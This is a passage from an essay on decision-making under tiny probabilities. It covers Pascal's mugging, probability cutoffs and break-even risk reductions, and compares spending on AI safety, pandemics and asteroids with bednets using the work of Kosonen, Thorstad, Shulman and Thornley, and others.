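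Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* gives the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 as $11.8 million, within a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. The programme breaks even if it reduces the risk by 2.6 in 10 million at the main figure, 4.3 in 10 million at the low end of the range, or 1.8 in 10 million at the high end. Inflation and rising incomes would probably make a later figure higher, which would lower the break-even reduction. All of these reductions are more than 200 times smaller than Buffon's cutoff of 1 in 10,000, even though the calculation counts only people now living in the United States.

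### Adding future lives

The next table keeps the programme's cost at $1 billion and varies the number of lives at stake. The middle column values each life at $10 million, a figure based on what people pay to protect themselves, which makes it awkward to apply to people who don't exist yet. The last column avoids putting a dollar value on lives by comparing the programme with bednets, which at $4,000 a life would save 250,000 people for the same money.

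| Lives at stake | Break-even at $10 million a life | Break-even against bednets |
|---|---|---|
| 330 million (Americans today) | 3 in 10 million | 1 in 1,300 |
| 8 billion (everyone today) | 1 in 80 million | 1 in 32,000 |
| 10¹⁴ | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 400 million |
| 10¹⁶ | 1 in 100 trillion | 1 in 40 billion |
| 10²⁴ | 1 in 10²² | 1 in 4 × 10¹⁸ |

A donor choosing between this programme and bednets should require a risk reduction at least 2,500 times as large as an official who values lives at $10 million would. The size of the future matters even more. A reduction of one in a billion is worse than bednets if 10¹⁴ lives are at stake and much better if 10¹⁶ are, so whether one in a billion is too small depends on how many people the future is likely to hold.

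Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, reverses the calculation and asks how large the future must be for an action to be worthwhile. She is answering critics who say that longtermism depends on improbable scenarios such as space settlement and digital minds, and that without them there are too few future people. In her example, a donor has $10,000. Giving it to malaria prevention saves 2.5 lives in expectation. Giving it to work on asteroids, pandemics or artificial intelligence lowers the probability of catastrophe in the next 100 years by the amount in the second column. Dividing 2.5 by that amount gives the number of future people at which the two gifts are equally good. The last column assumes a constant population of 11 billion and lives of 80 years.

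| Use of $10,000 | Reduction in risk | Future people needed | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid detection | 1 in 33,000 trillion | 83,000 trillion | About 600 million |
| Pandemic prevention | 1 in 50 trillion | 125 trillion | About 900,000 |
| AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | 25 billion | About 180 |

Kosonen compares these requirements with several estimates of how long humanity might last on Earth. If natural dangers were the only ones, she would expect humanity to last at least 87,000 more years. About 12 trillion people would live in that time, far more than AI safety requires but too few for pandemic prevention or asteroid detection. If humanity lasted another million years, roughly the lifespan of a typical species in the human family, there would be 140 trillion people, just enough for pandemic prevention. Asteroid detection would require humanity to survive for most of the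 billion years that the Earth may stay habitable.

An online digest of the paper, *Summary*, gives the requirement for AI safety as 265 years, while 25 billion people at 11 billion per 80 years take 182 years. The first figure is humanity's expected lifespan from today. The second is the expected number of years after the next 100, which is the period Kosonen counts as the far future. She assumes that the annual risk of extinction is constant. At 0.377 per cent a year, humanity's expected lifespan is 1/0.00377, or 265 years. Humanity has a 68.5 per cent chance of surviving the first 100 years, and 68.5 per cent of 265 is 182. The condition therefore holds if the risk of extinction over the next century is no more than about 31 per cent.

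The figure for AI safety is so low because Kosonen assumes, following Greaves and MacAskill, that an AI catastrophe has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening in the next century and that $1 billion of safety work would remove 1 per cent of that chance. The 0.1 per cent may be too cautious, since AI researchers gave 5 per cent in a survey she cites. Nobody has measured how much of the risk $1 billion would remove. If it removed a thousandth as much as she assumes, the donor would need 25 trillion future people, who would take about 180,000 years to be born.

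### Cost-benefit studies with little or no far future

Several economists and philosophers have asked what prevention is worth if we give almost no weight to the far future. Shulman and Thornley consider catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people. They estimate that a decade of precautions, including prototype vaccines, waste water monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and AI safety research, would cost the United States less than $400 billion. They assume that these precautions would lower the probability of such a catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000.

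As the world has fewer than 9 billion people, at least five in nine would die, so each American's risk would fall by about 0.055 percentage points. This would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the official range, and discount the total over ten years at 7 per cent a year, the highest official rate. The result is $646 billion. About 80 per cent of that, $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive, so the precautions would be worth buying even if only the benefit to them counted.

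On these figures, the precautions break even if they reduce the risk by about 1 in 1,600, or 1 in 1,300 if only living Americans count. That leaves little margin below the 1 in 1,000 reduction that Shulman and Thornley assume, although they think 5 in 1,000 is more likely. They support their assumption by imagining a very large set of worlds that together represent our uncertainty about this one. They find it plausible that the precautions would avert a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand of those worlds.

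They start from a risk of 1.85 per cent for the decade, which they derive from estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord of 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for nuclear war over a century. The precautions would therefore have to remove about a twentieth of the danger. If the danger were ten times smaller and they still removed a twentieth of it, the benefit would be about $65 billion and the package would fail. (The measures against pandemics might still pass, because Shulman and Thornley calculate that those pay for themselves by making outbreaks like Covid-19 less likely.)

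Break-even also depends on who is paying. Shulman and Thornley imagine a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by the same 0.1 points. On their cautious figures, it would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the bill. They deliberately leave out future generations, because a large enough V would require a government to impose extreme sacrifices on living people for minuscule reductions in risk, for example by cutting pensions and medical care to fund sealed underground colonies. They argue that no democracy could keep up such a policy. That is a reason for governments to use the smaller V, but it doesn't show that the larger one is wrong.

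Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, looks for the best amount to spend, which is the point where the last dollar buys a dollar's worth of safety. In his first rough estimate, a 1 per cent increase in spending lowers the risk by 0.01 per cent of its level, the risk is 1 per cent, and an average American's remaining life is worth 180 times a year's consumption ($10 million divided by $56,000). Multiplying 0.01 by 1 per cent by 180 gives a ratio of safety spending to consumption of 1.8 per cent, which is roughly the share of national income to spend.

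His full model gives a much larger answer. Its main case assumes a one-time 1 per cent risk of extinction after ten years. Unlimited spending could cut that risk by half, and spending one year's entire national income would cut it by a quarter. People who cared only about their own lives should then spend 15.8 per cent of national income on safety in each of the ten years.

In some cases, the best amount to spend on safety in the model is zero. Jones derives an approximate condition for this by multiplying three quantities: the share of the removable risk that one year's national income would eliminate, the number of years available, and the amount people would pay to remove that risk, as a fraction of a year's income. If the product is less than one, even the first dollar of spending buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. In the main case the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If the initial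 risk is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the product is 0.3. With his other assumptions unchanged, spending stops being worthwhile when the initial risk falls below about 0.3 per cent. This threshold would halve if the value of life doubled, and it applies to the level of risk, not to how much spending reduces it.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges, including initial risks from 0 to 2 per cent. The best amount of safety spending was zero in 33.1 per cent of them, and the average was 8.1 per cent of national income. When he added some concern for future generations, equivalent to one more population the size of today's, the share at zero fell to 15.0 per cent. When he left future generations out but allowed initial risks of up to 10 per cent, the share was 12.8 per cent. These shares depend on the ranges he chose, so 33.1 per cent isn't the probability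 that safety spending would be wasted. The best amount was zero when low risk was combined with ineffective spending, and an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would also reject spending in those cases.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider outcomes ranging from extraordinary abundance to extinction that might follow the arrival of AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. They find that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies large investments in safety. If nothing can eliminate the risk of extinction, a planner acting for humanity would often prefer not to develop such AI at all. They count long-run human welfare, so their conclusions depend more on the future than Jones's do in his main case.

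The planner prefers not to develop it unless there is no upper limit to how well off people can be at any one time. Abundance could then be good enough to outweigh the risk of extinction, although the planner would still give up a great deal to reduce that risk. So unlimited value can also be a reason to risk extinction.

### Why the value at stake may be smaller

Future lives lower the break-even probability only to the extent that future people are likely to exist. Someone who averts an extinction this century saves the expected future, and if later centuries are just as dangerous, that future may be short. Thorstad works out the consequences in *High risk, low reward*, using a simple model that he takes from Ord. Every century of human life has the same value v, and in every century there is the same probability r that humanity dies out. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, of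 surviving two (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

The future is worth four centuries of human life if r is 20 per cent, and 999 centuries if r is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that some action lowers this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and has no effect on later risks. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Survival secures this century's value, v, and also the expected value of all later centuries, v(1 − r)/r, which together make v/r. The action is therefore worth

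fr × v/r = fv.

The level of risk has cancelled out. Removing a tenth of a 20 per cent risk raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries. Removing a tenth of a 2 per cent risk raises it by 0.2 points, but survival is then worth 50 centuries. Either way the gain is a tenth of a century. Even removing this century's risk entirely would be worth only one century. In this model, a higher risk of extinction doesn't strengthen the case for prevention, as people often expect it to, because it makes V smaller in the same proportion as it makes d larger.

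With Kosonen's assumptions about population, a century contains about 14 billion lives. If the risk is 20 per cent a century, V is therefore about 69 billion lives, far below 10¹⁶. Her donor's $10,000 would save about seven lives if spent on AI safety, compared with 2.5 if spent on malaria prevention. It would save about a thousandth of a life if spent on pandemics, and far less if spent on asteroids. Of her three examples, then, only AI safety beats malaria prevention under this model, and that result depends on uncertain inputs.

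Thorstad tries several more generous versions, and none gives an astronomical value. If the value of a century grows steadily, so that the tenth century from now is ten times as valuable as this one, removing a tenth of a 20 per cent risk is worth half a century. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, the same reduction is worth 4.5 centuries. With no growth, removing a tenth of the risk in every future century would be worth five-ninths of a century.

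V would also shrink if the benefit of averting an extinction faded. If the benefit halved every century, the total could never exceed twice the first century's. The forum post *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* argues that the benefit does fade, partly by analogy with global health programmes, whose measurable effects decay to nothing over years or decades. The analogy is doubtful because other causes can make up for a health programme that never happened, while nothing can make up for an extinction. The benefit of survival would still fade if humanity was likely to die out later anyway, but the argument would then depend on the same assumption as Thorstad's model.

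The usual reply is that the danger won't last. On this view, which people often trace to the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity is living through a "time of perils". New technologies have made the risk high, but if people learn to manage them, the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there. Suppose there are N dangerous centuries, including this one, and then a safe future with an expected value of S. Almost all the value of a large benefit then comes from the term

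fr × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × S.

This is the increase in the chance of surviving the present century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries and by the value of the safe period. The table gives the full value, in centuries of human life, of cutting a 20 per cent risk this century by a tenth.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
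| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

(The text of Thorstad's paper gives 160 for two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1 per cent, but his formula gives 16.) The reply works only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad doubts that we have good reason to expect both. If new technology is what makes the present dangerous, more powerful technology could make the future worse. He thinks the hope that humanity will become wiser lacks detail. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks this century at about 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for all existential risks. Whoever released an engineered disease could probably also get it to Mars. Thorstad sets aside the possibility that advanced AI would itself end the danger.

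Doubt about the time of perils reduces V less than one might expect, because expected value is an average over possibilities. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure that the risk will stay at 20 per cent for ever, and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01 per cent. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 160, or about 1.7 centuries. That is 17 times what it would be worth if she were certain that the risk would stay at 20 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from a hypothesis she thinks is almost certainly false. The estimate of V therefore also depends on a small probability of vast value, which some critics distrust.

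### What the formula says to the mugger

The break-even formula gives sensible answers when V has a known limit, even a very high one. If V has no upper limit, C/V can be arbitrarily close to zero, so Bostrom's mugger can promise enough happy days to bring the break-even probability below whatever credence Pascal settles on. Finding a better use for the money doesn't help Pascal for long, because the mugger can raise his promise until it beats any finite alternative. Pascal could refuse if he believed in an upper limit to how good things can get, or in a probability cutoff, but neither belief follows from the formula, and both lead to strange choices in other cases.

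## The probability of the risk, of the joint effort and of one contribution

In the break-even formula, d is the amount by which an action lowers the probability of a catastrophe. It can easily be confused with the probability of the catastrophe itself, and the d of a large joint effort with the d of one person's share in it. The table shows all three probabilities for AI, using Kosonen's cautious estimate of the risk over the next century, 1 in 1,000, and Ord's 2020 estimate of 1 in 10. Both columns use Kosonen's assumption that $1 billion of safety work would remove a hundredth of the risk and that every dollar would help equally.

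| Event | Cautious estimate | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An AI catastrophe happens if nobody does the extra work | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| $1 billion of safety work prevents it | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| A gift of $10,000 prevents it | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 million |

A catastrophe with a probability of 1 in 10 is alarmingly likely, but a $10,000 donation has only a 1 in 100 million chance of preventing it. Someone who says the probability is too small to act on could mean the probability in any row of the table.

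### How likely the catastrophes are

The Low Risks Argument, as Kosonen calls it, is that existential catastrophes are so improbable that we should decide as if none will happen. The argument needs a time limit, because humanity will almost certainly die out eventually. The next table compares estimates she cites of risk over a century with the cutoffs of Buffon (1 in 10,000), Condorcet (1 in 144,768) and Monton (1 in 2 quadrillion).

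| Danger over a century | Estimate | Cutoffs it exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Any existential catastrophe (Ord) | 1 in 6 | All three |
| AI (Ord) | 1 in 10 | All three |
| Engineered pandemic (Ord) | 1 in 30 | All three |
| AI (Greaves and MacAskill) | At least 1 in 1,000 | All three |
| Extinction by pandemic (Greaves and MacAskill) | 1 in 22,000 | Condorcet's and Monton's |
| Asteroid or comet (Ord) | 1 in 1 million | Monton's only |
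| Extinction by a large asteroid | 1 in 15 billion | Monton's only |

The Low Risks Argument therefore succeeds against asteroid defence if we use Buffon's or Condorcet's cutoff, and fails for AI under all three cutoffs. For pandemics, the result depends on which estimate we use. Published estimates of the probability of an extinction-level pandemic range from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50, and the 1 in 22,000 figure is a geometric mean of the estimates from the two methods that give lower values.

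All of these estimates date from 2021 or earlier, before today's AI systems existed, as does the 2018 survey in which AI researchers put the risk at 5 per cent. Those researchers saw only an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. The figures are best read as a record of what informed people thought at the time. But they would have to be very wrong for the Low Risks Argument to hold. Ord's figure for AI would fall to Buffon's cutoff only if it were a thousand times too high, and even the cautious figure would have to be ten times too high.

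### A high risk is not enough

People who work on AI safety sometimes hear that they have fallen for a Pascal's mugging. A common reply is that the risk is far higher than one in a quadrillion. Many people in the field put it at 10 per cent or more, and people deal with 10 per cent chances all the time.

Thornley (2026), who wrote the American cost-benefit study with Shulman, rejects this reply in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, where p(doom) means the probability of an AI catastrophe. In his story, everyone knows that God will flip a coin at the end of time to send all of humanity to heaven or hell. A stranger offers to make the coin land the right way in return for your wallet. You give him a one-in-a-bajillion chance of telling the truth, and he reminds you that the coin will settle the fate of ten bajillion people. When you say that this sounds like a Pascal's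 mugging, he answers that it can't be one, because the probability of hell is 50 per cent.

Nobody should find this persuasive. Handing over the wallet has only a minuscule chance of changing the result, and that chance would be the same if hell were much less likely. The example would work equally well with an asteroid that has an even chance of hitting the Earth in place of God, as one reader's exchange with Thornley brought out.

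Another reader defended the usual reply, arguing that people who point to the high risk are mostly discussing what society or the US government should do, and that they assume a determined society could greatly reduce the danger. Thornley accepted this. He thinks that if a catastrophe is likely, it is safe to assume that a government has a good chance of averting it, but far too doubtful to assume the same of one person. The assumption can fail even for governments, since someone may think a catastrophe is likely precisely because she thinks it is almost impossible to prevent.

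Thornley believes that individuals have a high enough chance, since his readers are at most about four degrees of separation from presidents and the heads of AI companies. But being connected to a president is not the same as being able to change what the president does. If each person in a chain of four has a 1-in-20 chance of persuading the next, the chance of persuading the president is 1 in 160,000, which is below both Buffon's cutoff and Condorcet's. The chance of averting the catastrophe is lower still, because persuading the president might not be enough.

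A contribution can also do harm. A reader of Lewis's essay on small probabilities points out that safety research might accidentally speed up the development of dangerous systems, or set a young field on the wrong path. The formula should therefore use the chance of averting a catastrophe minus the chance of causing one. Someone with a 3-in-a-million chance of averting it and a 2-in-a-million chance of causing it has a net chance of one in a million.

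### The No Difference Argument

Kosonen considers a version of this worry that relies on a cutoff. In *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* she calls it the strongest of the arguments against longtermism that she examines. For her donor with $10,000, the No Difference Argument has four premises:

1. The probability that her gift decides whether an AI catastrophe happens is about one in 10 billion.
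2. She should give no weight to a probability below her cutoff, and her cutoff is higher than one in 10 billion.
3. The probability to compare with the cutoff is that of her own gift making the difference.
4. The same money would almost certainly do good if she spent it on bednets.

She should therefore buy bednets. Kosonen explains why by dividing the possibilities into three. The chance that the catastrophe happens whatever the donor does is about 1 in 1,000, and the chance that it doesn't happen whatever she does is about 999 in 1,000. Her gift matters only in the remaining one-in-10-billion case. If she ignores that case, the gift achieves nothing in either of the others.

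The fourth premise is fairly safe. The bednets save 2.5 lives on average, and if the chances of saving each life are independent, the probability of saving at least one is about 92 per cent.

The second premise depends heavily on the cutoff. Monton's cutoff is 1 in 2,000 trillion, which is 200,000 times lower than 1 in 10 billion, so a donor who used it would count her gift to AI safety in full. She would also count a gift to pandemic prevention (a 1 in 50 trillion chance), but not one to asteroid detection (a 1 in 33,000 trillion chance).

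Whether a contribution passes the cutoff also depends on the donor's wealth. If the effect of a gift is proportional to its size, a donor to AI safety would pass Condorcet's cutoff by giving about $700 million, and Buffon's by giving more than $10 billion. Kosonen accepts that some very rich donors, and some people who work on the problem directly, may have a large enough chance of making a difference. Two donors with the same evidence, values and cutoff could then reach opposite conclusions about whether to prioritise the far future because one of them had more money. Rich people can do more, so that difference isn't absurd. But 70,000 donors who give $10,000 each do as much as one donor who gives $700 million, and under Condorcet's cutoff each of the 70,000 should buy bednets instead.

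### A million interceptors

Kosonen raises this difficulty with a case about an asteroid that will almost certainly hit the Earth unless someone stops it. Many separate defence systems could fire at it. Each has a tiny chance of success, and firing requires a small sacrifice.

Suppose there are a million interceptors, each with an independent 1-in-100,000 chance of deflecting the asteroid. If they all fire, the probability that they all miss is 0.99999 to the power of a million, or about 1 in 22,000, so the Earth has a 99.995 per cent chance of surviving. But 1 in 100,000 is below Buffon's cutoff. An operator who uses that cutoff ignores the chance that her interceptor will make the difference and counts only the cost of firing, so she doesn't fire. If every operator reasons this way, nobody fires and the asteroid hits.

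Following Parfit, Kosonen calls such a case an each-we dilemma. Each person does what is best by the theory's standard, and they all end up worse off by that same standard.

People who maximise expected value don't have this problem. If nobody else fires, an operator has a 1-in-100,000 chance of saving 8 billion people, which equals 80,000 lives saved in expectation. If everyone else fires, her shot matters only when the other 999,999 miss. Her chance of making the difference is then about 1 in 2.2 billion, which equals 3.6 lives saved in expectation.

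The dilemma also arises for real policy proposals. The precautions that Shulman and Thornley recommend to the US government would lower the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 1,000, which is above Buffon's cutoff. If 100,000 people carried them out and contributed equally, each would account for a reduction of one in 100 million. An official who used Buffon's cutoff could therefore approve the programme, but staff who used the same cutoff would have no reason to work on it for the sake of reducing the risk.

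Kosonen thinks that anyone who wants to keep a cutoff must therefore take other people's choices into account, and ask whether the group has a large enough chance of making a difference. One way to do this is to lower the cutoff until such dilemmas no longer arise. The other is to pool the choices, so that nobody may ignore her own small chance if the combined chance is above the cutoff. Monton and Nicholas Smith already say something like this about one person who makes many similar choices over time.

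A cutoff as low as Monton's avoids the worst of the problem even without pooling. If 8 billion people each act once, each with a chance of success just below 1 in 2 quadrillion, their combined chance is at most 1 in 250,000. By ignoring their individual chances, they would give up 32,000 lives in expectation, which is bad, but not as bad as giving up an almost certain rescue.

As Kosonen points out, Bostrom's mugger either has magical powers or he doesn't, so the chance that somebody gets the reward is still tiny even if a vast number of people pay him. Likewise, if all the interceptors shared one untested design with a 1-in-100,000 chance of working, firing a million of them would be no better than firing one. AI safety research probably falls between these cases and those where each attempt succeeds or fails independently. Different groups try different methods, but they may all rely on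 the same assumption, for instance that there is enough time to solve the problem. If they do, and that assumption has a 1-in-50 chance of being true, adding researchers can't raise the chance of success above 1 in 50.

For AI safety, Kosonen puts the group's chance at 1 in 100,000 or more, based on the cautious estimate of what $1 billion buys, and calls this non-negligible. A chance of 1 in 100,000 is above Condorcet's cutoff but only a tenth of Buffon's, so someone who used Buffon's could still dismiss the whole effort unless the group spent more than $10 billion or the risk was higher. Apart from that case, her reply implies that if a defender of cutoffs pools contributions, the donor's gift to AI safety counts. If he doesn't, following a cutoff like his means the asteroid hits, which is a strong reason to give the cutoff up.

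### Whose probability should count

A reader who commented on *Summary*, the online digest of Kosonen's paper, doubts that a consequentialist has any reason to pool. A consequentialist judges an action by its outcomes, so she compares the possible outcomes of each of her options and their probabilities. The success rate of a million interceptors is relevant only if she can get the others to fire, since otherwise firing them all isn't one of her options.

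As the reader notes, this doesn't show that a cutoff is right. The operator who maximises expected value fires because of her own chance of stopping the asteroid, and doesn't need to consider the group's chance. The objection is a problem only for a consequentialist who wants both a cutoff and to stop the asteroid.

Pooling can also lead to perverse advice. Under Buffon's cutoff, an operator with the only interceptor in the world should stand down, because the group's chance is 1 in 100,000. If there are a million interceptors and the other operators are going to fire, she should fire too, although her shot is about 22,000 times less likely to make the difference.

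One answer comes from rule consequentialism, the view that people should follow the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. Everyone would be better off if all the operators accepted a rule to fire, so each of them should fire. This explains why the group matters, but the reader asks why anyone should care what would happen if everybody followed a rule, when no one can choose what everybody does. Someone who follows the rule when the others don't may make things worse by her own standards. The philosopher Joseph Mendola, whom the reader cites, argued that it is too strong in any case to demand that a theory have the best results when everyone accepts it. Aliens might punish people for following whatever theory they had adopted, and then even consequentialism would fail the test.

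Evidential decision theory gives a different answer. On this theory, the best action is the one you would be gladdest to learn you had chosen, given everything that choice would indicate about the world. If 100,000 operators think exactly as you do, your decision to fire is strong evidence that they will fire too, and the chance of success given that you fire is at least 63 per cent. If only ten operators, including you, think alike, and you expect the rest to stand down, the chance is 1 in 10,000, which Buffon would still ignore. So this answer works only when enough people reason alike, and Kosonen says that it fails when your choice is poor evidence of theirs. The reader doubts that such correlations on Earth are strong enough to matter, but thinks that we may well live in an enormous multiverse containing many more people who reason as we do, and counts this in favour of longtermism.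 That argument is itself speculative, so it is unlikely to reassure someone who adopted a cutoff to avoid speculative arguments.

Kosonen also describes views on which a person can have a reason to act even if she makes no difference herself. Perhaps groups have reasons to do things, and their members have reasons to do their part. Julia Nefsky, another philosopher, argues that an action can help to bring about a result if it is still open whether enough people will act that way, even when the result won't depend on this one action. That fits many cases of voting, but Nefsky suggests that cases are different when each person has a small independent chance of triggering the result. These views give the operators a reason to fire, but to use them, someone who cares only about outcomes would have to accept a new kind of reason.

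### Votes, seat belts and reactors

Another defence of small contributions compares them to voting. Wiblin (2012) gave an early version in *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either*. People accept voting and campaigning even though one person is extremely unlikely to change the result, so he sees no reason to object to work on existential risk because one person is unlikely to make the difference. Kokotajlo (2018) extends the comparison in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, arguing that it is difficult to find a view that rules out mainstream longtermist projects without also ruling out seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors.

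The examples in the next table test this. The figure for voting is the estimate that Lewis cites. The seat belt figures start from a one-in-a-million risk of death over 500 miles and assume that a belt halves it. The reactor is an invented example in which a better design cuts the yearly chance of core damage from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 200,000.

| Action | Chance that it makes the difference |
|---|---|
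| A year of running the safer reactor | 1 in 22,000 |
| Wearing a seat belt for 500 miles | 1 in 2 million |
| One vote among 100 million | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| Wearing a seat belt for one mile | 1 in 1 billion |
| $10,000 for AI safety | 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 100 million |
| $10,000 for pandemic prevention | 1 in 50 trillion |
| $10,000 for asteroid detection | 1 in 33,000 trillion |

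On Ord's estimate of the risk, the gift to AI safety is about as likely to matter as a vote in a large election. On the cautious estimate, it is at least a hundred times less likely to matter. The gifts to pandemic prevention and asteroid detection are far less likely to matter than the ordinary actions. A cutoff of one in 2 billion would allow all the ordinary actions in the table and exclude every gift except the one to AI safety, which would pass only on the higher estimates. So the comparison with ordinary actions supports some longtermist projects at best, and only if their supporters' estimates are right.

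That cutoff is still hard to apply consistently. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* describes a driver who decides at the start of each mile whether to wear her seat belt. If her cutoff were slightly above one in a billion, she would drive all 500 miles without it, although she would have worn it if she had considered the journey as a whole. Lowering the cutoff doesn't help, because she could decide yard by yard instead. She could avoid the problem by pooling the miles, but she would then need a reason not to pool 70,000 separate gifts as well.

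One possible reason is that the ordinary cases involve a group that is sure, or nearly sure, to succeed. Voters together certainly decide who wins an election, and seat belts certainly save many lives across a country in a year. By contrast, a billion dollars of AI safety work has between a 1-in-100,000 and a 1-in-1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, according to the first table. Someone who pooled contributions and used Buffon's cutoff could therefore vote, wear a seat belt and, on the cautious estimate, refuse to fund AI safety. Kokotajlo said this kind of view was difficult to find. The view has all the problems of pooling, and it gives no reason to refuse if the joint effort has a good chance of success.

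The comparison may also fail because we know much more about seat belts and elections than about AI. Investigators can count crashes, and election analysts have past results and polls. A reader of Lewis's essay says the chance that a year of his own work on AI safety would prevent a catastrophe depends on five guesses, each uncertain by a factor of ten. If all five were wrong by that much in the same direction, their product would be wrong by a factor of 100,000. If the errors were independent, it would typically be wrong by a factor of around 170.

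Another reader concludes that size isn't what makes a probability Pascalian. If voting is worthwhile in an election that affects N people because the chance of deciding it is about 1 in N, it should be worthwhile however large N is. He would accept a one-in-a-trillion chance of averting extinction at face value if it came from good astronomical data, but would heavily discount a figure that someone had more or less made up.

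Lewis replies that this concern is reasonable, but that it is better to address it by adjusting the probability estimate than by adopting a rule about which probabilities to dismiss. Someone who finds the case for AI risk outlandish should lower her estimate, by several orders of magnitude if necessary, and then treat the result like any other probability. If Kosonen's donor cut her estimated chance by a factor of 100, to one in a trillion, her gift would match bednets only if it protected 2.5 trillion future lives, about a fifth of the number who would live if humanity lasted another 87,000 years.

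## How the description of a risk decides whether it passes a cutoff

Lewis's advice to adjust the estimate concerns how likely a danger is, but whether a danger passes a cutoff also depends on how someone divides it up, as the seat belt example showed. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging* gives the example of an existential risk of 1 in 100 per century, which is about 1 in 5.2 billion per minute. Someone whose cutoff is one in a billion has to take this risk seriously when she considers the whole century and ignore it when she considers any one minute. She could therefore ignore the entire risk by considering the century one minute at a time.

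Any cutoff has this problem if the periods are short enough. The table shows how short a period must be for a steady risk to fall below the cutoffs of Buffon, Condorcet and Monton.

| Cutoff | Risk of 1 in 100 per century | Risk of 1 in 6 per century |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | About a year | 20 days |
| Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | 25 days | 33 hours |
| Monton, 1 in 2 quadrillion | 0.16 milliseconds | 0.009 milliseconds |

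Someone who applied Buffon's cutoff of 1 in 10,000 to each day separately could ignore a danger that had a 97 per cent chance of wiping out humanity within a century, because the probability on any one day would be just below the cutoff.

Nobody plans a fraction of a millisecond at a time, but some risks are small enough to fall below Monton's cutoff when they are divided into hours. The chance that a large asteroid will end humanity this century is about 1 in 15 billion, well above the cutoff. Kosonen considers describing such an event as an impact between 13:00 and 14:00 on a particular day. The chance for a single hour is about 1 in 13 quadrillion, which is below the cutoff.

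Two people can each choose one sensible description of a risk, keep to it, and still get opposite answers, as a case in *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) shows. Boris and Doris are army commanders with an absolute duty not to kill civilians. Each wants to test a missile that has a 0.4 per cent chance of going astray, and both ignore probabilities below 0.3 per cent. If Boris's missile goes astray, it will hit a building with 100 people in it. If Doris's does, it is equally likely to hit a building with 99 people in it or one with 101. Boris must not fire, because 0.4 per cent is above the cutoff. Doris faces two possible disasters at 0.2 per cent each, so she ignores both and fires.

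Each test would kill 0.4 people in expectation. Both commanders' descriptions are natural, since Doris faces two different disasters and Boris only one. As Barrington points out, a risk can also consist of any number of disasters. Suppose Doris's missile had a 99 per cent chance of going astray, with 331 equally likely targets and a different number of people in each. Every disaster would have a probability just under 0.3 per cent, so she would ignore them all and treat the 1 per cent chance of a safe test as a certainty.

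### Ignoring improbable outcomes

A more exact rule might avoid such results. The simplest candidate is naive discounting, which earlier gave prices for the St. Petersburg game. If t is the cutoff, p the probability of an outcome and u its utility, the value of an option is

(sum of p × u) ÷ (sum of p),

where both sums include only the outcomes whose probability is at least t. The best option is the one with the highest value.

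This formula gives no answer when every outcome's probability is below the cutoff. Suppose someone gives you one of 20,000 lottery tickets, each of which wins a different prize between $1,000 and $2,000. Every prize has a 1-in-20,000 chance, which is below Buffon's cutoff. Both sums are therefore zero, and zero divided by zero is undefined, even though you are certain to win at least $1,000. *More on discounting small probabilities* (Pruss 2022) makes the general point that every possibility in a large enough lottery has a small probability.

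Lowering the cutoff far enough lets some of the prizes reach it, unless the size of the prize varies continuously. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a gift of extra happy life whose length is a random number between zero and one year. The probability of getting any exact length is zero, so every cutoff above zero excludes every possible length. An ordinary expected value calculation gives half a year.

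Naive discounting also goes wrong when there are only two outcomes. Under Buffon's cutoff, a free ticket with a 1-in-20,000 chance of winning $1 million has the same value as no ticket. This violates dominance, the principle that an option is better if it is at least as good in every case and better in some case with a positive probability. Monton would add dominance to his theory to deal with such cases. Kosonen considers a more general fix, in which ordinary expected utility breaks any tie, and shows that it fails too, using an example where the cutoff is 3 per cent and every dollar is worth the same.

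| Probability of each case | 49% | 1% | 1% | 49% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Gamble B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

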